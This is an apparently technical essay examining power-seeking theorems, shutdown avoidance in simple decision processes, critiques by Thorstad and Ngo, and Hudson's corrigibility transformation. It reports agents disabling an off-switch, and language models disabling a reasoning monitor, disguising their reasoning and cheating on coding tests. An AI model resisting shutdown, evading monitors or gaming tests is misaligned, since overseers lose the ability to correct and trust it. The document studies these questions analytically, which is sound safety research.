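Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. From Off, the agent receives $R(\text{Off})$ at every later step, so the POWER of Off is the average of one such number, 1/2. From Working, the agent can stay there or move to Off and stay there. It chooses the state with the higher reward, so the POWER of Working is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. With $k$ states where the agent can stay, all at most one step away, POWER is $k/(k+1)$. A state adds less to POWER if the agent can only pass through it. If the agent can stay in the first of two states but visit the second only every other step, the first has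 POWER 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Disabling the switch leads to Working and serving leads to Off, so disabling seeks POWER in the paper's sense. But disabling is optimal for only half of the reward functions. The agent can go straight from Start to either state and stay there, so disabling is optimal exactly when Working has a higher reward than Off, which is as likely as Off having the higher reward.

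An appendix to the paper gives an example where the action that leads to the state with more POWER is less likely to be optimal. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. Another leads to a state with POWER 2/3, from which it can reach only two of them. An agent that knows its reward function doesn't benefit from access to end states it will never choose, and the first action is a longer route to the two shared end states. The second action is therefore optimal with probability 2/3 when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

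### The permutation argument

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. If Off were the only state that gave reward, it would have the most POWER. The paper avoids relying on one distribution by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements.

If a reward function makes Off better than Working, swapping the two states' rewards makes Working better than Off. Swapping them again restores the original, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. Therefore, among all the rearrangements of any set of rewards, those that make Off better can't outnumber those that make Working better. The paper calls such a set of rearrangements an orbit. In its theorems, "most" means that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make an option better as make it worse. This definition includes ties, such as the one in the three-state process.

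A strict majority requires an extra option. Suppose the agent can also reach a second live state from Working and stay there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the three resting places, and Off gets the 10 in only two of them.

The main theorem concerns average reward, which is the mean reward around the cycle where the agent ends up. Roughly, if one set of cycles contains a copy of another set, with some states exchanged, then the larger set contains a best cycle for at least as many reward functions as the smaller one. The theorem also requires that the agent's other useful cycles share no states with these two sets. So agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up staying in any particular state if they could stay in another one instead.

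This result applies equally to a robot that could idle at one particular spot in a room. The robot can pass through that spot on its way elsewhere, but an agent can't leave Off once it enters, so it must avoid Off if it is to end up anywhere else. The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man without its usual score. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of cycles reachable, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

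### How strong the tendency is

With more live states, we can calculate the strength of the tendency exactly. Suppose an agent that disables the switch can reach $n$ live states, counting Working, and stay in any of them. No cycle has a higher average than its best state, so a best policy ends by staying in the state with the highest reward. If the $n+1$ rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to come first. Off is therefore average-optimal with probability

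$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This is 1/2 for the original process, 1/10 for nine live states and 1/100 for 99. For $n = 2$ it is 1/3, which matches the two arrangements in six.

To test the formula, we can keep nine live states and change one assumption at a time:

| Change | Probability that Off is optimal |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| all live states share one random reward | 50% |
| Off always has reward 0.9, live rewards are uniform from 0 to 1 | 39% |
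| Off always has reward 0, live rewards are uniform from 0 to 1 | 0% |
| nine separate off states, each with its own random reward | 50% |

In the second row, reward depends only on whether the agent is on, so the number of live states makes no difference. The fourth row combines positive rewards before shutdown with the common convention that nothing after shutdown counts. That convention explains why the agent avoids Off, without any need to count live states.

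The formula also assumes average reward. Suppose there are two live states, Working and one beyond it, and rewards are uniform. The agent may then accept Off even if the farther state pays slightly more, because it would have to pass through a poorly paid Working first. Off is optimal with probability

$$\frac13 + \frac{1-\gamma}{6},$$

which is 35% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and rises to 50% as $\gamma$ approaches 0. A short-sighted agent compares only the next two states, however many lie behind them.

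### Which reward functions to count

A critic raised a more general problem in an online discussion with Turner. The state of any process can be extended with a log of all past actions. No state then repeats, so the graph becomes a tree. If every state has the same number of actions, including Off, where actions change only the log, the tree branches in the same way everywhere. In a ten-step run with two actions per state, 512 complete histories begin with serving and 512 begin with disabling. The log affects nothing else in the process, but if each new state has its own random reward, both branches have the same POWER and each is optimal half the time, however many live states the original process had.

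Turner agreed that the tendency disappears for most reward functions on the enlarged states, but replied that few of these resemble goals that anyone would give an agent. Most of them assign unrelated rewards to the same situation depending on how the agent got there. If we draw only from reward functions that ignore the log, the probability is again $1/(n+1)$. The critic answered that such a log needn't be artificial, since a security camera in the room also records what the agent does, and its recording is part of the state of the world. The critic therefore preferred to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, giving simpler ones more weight.

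So the tendency depends on how we weight reward functions, and the theorem gives every rearrangement in an orbit the same weight. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. Unequal weights can easily reverse the result. For example, suppose there are nine live states, and designers are 81 times as likely to choose any given reward function that favours Off as any given one that doesn't. Off is then optimal with probability $81/(81+9) = 90\%$. The paper responds that designers do try to choose well, but may find it hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives. That is a plausible claim about designers, but it doesn't follow from the symmetry of the graph.

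### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems fall well short of what a case for existential risk needs. Such a case must show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Showing that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue some of it, isn't enough. Money also helps with many goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they care about other things as well.

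Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance comes late in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous system. It gives no reason to expect the system to be dangerous. The theorem is also compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it values that state most. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but it presents this as an extrapolation and states that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

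Turner drew stronger conclusions elsewhere. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner suggested that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI picked the outcome that scored best. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This conclusion treats a share of reward functions as a probability about a real system, which is valid only if developers are about as likely to produce one rearrangement of a reward function as another.

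Thorstad calls this assumption designer neutrality and gives an example of how it can fail. Someone meets an old lady and can help, insult, mug or murder her. Under most rearrangements of the correct moral values over these four actions, helping is not the best choice, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to attack her.

Dreamland, Thorstad's large network of harmless off states, poses a dilemma. If a sensible agent would value all these states alike, we can't count them separately, and then it isn't clear why we should count live states separately. If each state would make Dreamland more attractive to the agent, developers can make shutdown attractive just by adding more of them. Adding states doesn't look like a real solution, since an agent with the rewards of the off-switch example would ignore Dreamland if every state there had a reward of 0. But that supports Thorstad's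 point, because it means counting states doesn't predict what an agent with a particular reward function will do.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against it. This objection seems weaker. A reward function determines which actions score best, and an agent may need very sophisticated reasoning to find them. The agent could understand the moral reasons against overpowering humanity perfectly and still have a reward function that gives them no weight.

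I think the theorem is most useful as a default for someone who knows nothing about how an agent's rewards came about. Anyone who knows the reward function can solve the Bellman equations instead of counting. Thorstad's critique doesn't affect those calculations.

### A goal that accepts shutdown

Designers can also look for a reward function that makes accepting shutdown optimal. The obvious attempts have side effects. An agent that gets a reward for shutting down has a reason to provoke shutdown requests, and one that cannot refuse them has a reason to block them beforehand. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a recipe that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one, meaning a goal that gives the agent no reason to avoid corrections. A goal here is a reward function together with a discount factor, and shutdown counts as one way of changing it. The recipe is as follows:

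1. Give every action two versions, one that refuses any change requested through an official channel and one that accepts it. Refusing must cost nothing.
2. For each action, calculate the Q-value of the refusing version under the original goal.
3. Pay the agent this Q-value as soon as it chooses the action, whichever version it chooses. Add a small bonus $\delta$ if it chooses to accept.
4. Set the agent's own discount factor to 0, so that it cares only about this payment.

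Suppose the operators in the off-switch example request shutdown after the agent serves, and the agent moves to Working if it refuses. At $\gamma = 0.9$, serving and then refusing is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$ under the original goal.

| Choice in Start | Value under the original goal | Payment under the new goal, $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| serve, refuse | 13 | 13 |
| serve, accept | 4 | 14 |
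| disable, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| disable, accept | 9 | 10 |

Under the original goal, the optimal policy is to serve and then refuse to shut down, while under the new goal it is to serve and then accept. Disabling the switch is a poor choice under both, because the agent gives up the reward of 4 to prevent a request it could refuse without losing anything. The bonus can be tiny, since it only has to break the tie between two versions of the same action. The agent receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

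Hudson's main theorem covers every goal that doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. Transforming such a goal produces a new one that is corrigible, in the sense that guaranteeing the goal's survival through official updates would never change which actions are optimal. The transformation also doesn't reduce performance before the first request, because some optimal policy for the new goal takes the same basic actions as an optimal policy for the old one. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects on the world whatever the agent's internal goal is.

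Some of the requirements could be hard to meet in practice. Blocking requests must lower the agent's return. If disabling the switch also gave a reward of 4 before leading to Working, it would be worth 13, the same as serving and refusing, and an optimal agent might disable the switch. The Q-values must also be accurate. In the table, serving is worth 4 more than disabling the switch, so errors of more than 2 in each entry can make the agent disable it. To learn these values from experience, the agent has to practise refusing during training. Since it otherwise behaves as the original goal requires, it can also do great damage before anyone asks it to stop, as Hudson acknowledges.

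Hudson tested the recipe in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. To reach its goal, the agent had to cross two squares that each triggered a shutdown with 90% probability, unless it first pressed a button to deactivate them. Only one of the squares was an official channel for shutdown requests. In the two test layouts where that square was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, close to the 90% rate at which requests were triggered. Under each of the four alternative set-ups, agents accepted shutdown in less than 10% of runs. Agents that had no option to refuse pressed the button for the official channel in 63% and 80% of runs.

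In a second gridworld, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update to a policy that collects only ripe fruit. When fruit was scarce, agents with the transformed goal accepted the update in 95% of cases, compared with 74% for agents that got a large reward for accepting and 5% for ordinary agents.

The third experiment used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each received 64 programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating, and a warning that a monitor would read its reasoning and block its code if it planned to cheat. When the models were told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1.0% of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on about 92% of tasks. But the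 new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may only show that they followed an explicit instruction. Hudson did not train language models on the transformed reward, and leaves that to future work.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Training can fall far short of the optimum. In the first gridworld, some agents received a reward of 128 for accepting an official shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal. An optimal agent would have accepted the shutdown and, if no request came, would have stepped back onto the square to trigger one. The trained agents accepted in only 9% of runs.

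Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in an online exchange with Turner that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. Ngo described an optimal tabular policy as "a cheat sheet" that lists the right action for every state, and contrasted it with skill at a task. Nobody could compute such a list for anything like the real world. Agents may also learn goals that differ from their reward function. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan towards outcomes.

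Turner replied that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start. We can predict that a chess champion won't let a beginner win in two moves, even if we can't predict the champion's opening. Similarly, if even we can see an alternative to shutdown that is better for a capable agent's goal, the agent is unlikely to overlook it. In a later note, Turner conceded that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and said that not listening had been a serious error. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

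The original paper already contained an example in which limited knowledge changes which state is better for the agent. One action leads to a state from which the agent can easily reach two end states. Another leads to a state from which it can reach three, but it has almost no chance of discovering how to reach two of them. With uniform random rewards, the second state has more POWER for an ideal agent (3/4 against 2/3), but the first is better for an agent that knows only the easy routes (2/3 against 1/2).

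*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption of optimality and considers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable from shutdown to survival if, whenever a setting leads it to choose shutdown, some rearrangement of that setting leads it to choose survival. If each setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ such rearrangements, and no two of these settings share one, then at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit lead to survival as to shutdown. This extends the $1/(n+1)$ calculation to many imperfect agents, including some that learn by trial and error. The result doesn't cover an agent that does the same thing whatever its reward.

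Whether real training is retargetable depends on how well it works. The paper's example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so rearranging the rewards can't make it go to other rooms. An algorithm that explores well enough to find a sword in another room will leave the first room if the sword gives more reward than the first room's key, so swapping the two rewards changes where it goes. The paper infers that stronger training methods will be more retargetable and so produce stronger tendencies to seek power, but it calls the extension to advanced agents speculative.

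A penalty for departing from a reference policy can also prevent retargeting. In the earlier example, where the reference policy rarely disables the switch, the best penalised policy at $\beta = 2$ nearly always serves, whether disabling is worth 5 more or 5 less than serving. At $\beta = 0.5$, swapping the values of serving and disabling changes the best policy from almost always serving to almost always disabling the switch.

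Even when a training method succeeds, the agent may not learn to pursue its reward. A footnote in the same paper points out that reward changes a network's parameters during training, but needn't become what the network pursues in new situations. This matters for the argument because rearranging the rewards may not rearrange the learned goals in the same way. Ngo objected to basing the argument on optimal policies but still saw a risk of power-seeking, so in a 2024 position paper he, Chan and Mindermann base their case on learned goals. They argue that systems trained like today's could acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and then seek power to achieve them.

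A system might learn to pursue reward as a goal. Working out what earns a high score helps on almost every task, while a habit such as "always press serve" helps only where serving is the right answer. Training on many different tasks might therefore favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. If so, calculations about reward-maximising agents would describe broadly trained systems better than narrowly trained ones. The relevant reward would be whatever the system believes earns a high score, which may differ from what its developers intended.

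### A checklist for claims about optimal policies

Before accepting a claim that "the optimal policy resists shutdown", a reader can check the following points:

- **Rewards.** Does the claim concern one reward function or a share of many? If it is a share, who chose the weights, and do they resemble what developers would actually produce?
- **Time.** Which discount factor or horizon does it use? In the off-switch example, the conclusion reverses at $\gamma = 0.8$.
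- **States.** How many states represent shutdown, can the agent leave them, and what do they pay? Would adding a log of past actions change the result?
- **Optimality.** Is the policy optimal in every state or only from the start? Are other policies tied with it or nearly as good?
- **"Tends to".** Does this mean a large majority, or only "at least half"?
- **Behaviour.** Is the result about the first action, about where the agent ends up, or about POWER? An action can lead to more POWER without being optimal.
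- **Alternatives.** Could the agent refuse a request instead of blocking it, and what would each cost?
- **Training.** Is there evidence that training finds the optimal policy and that the system pursues this reward outside training? Does a penalty keep it close to an earlier model?
- **Harm.** Does the argument stop at avoiding shutdown? If it goes on to taking resources or control from people, which additional premise supports that step?
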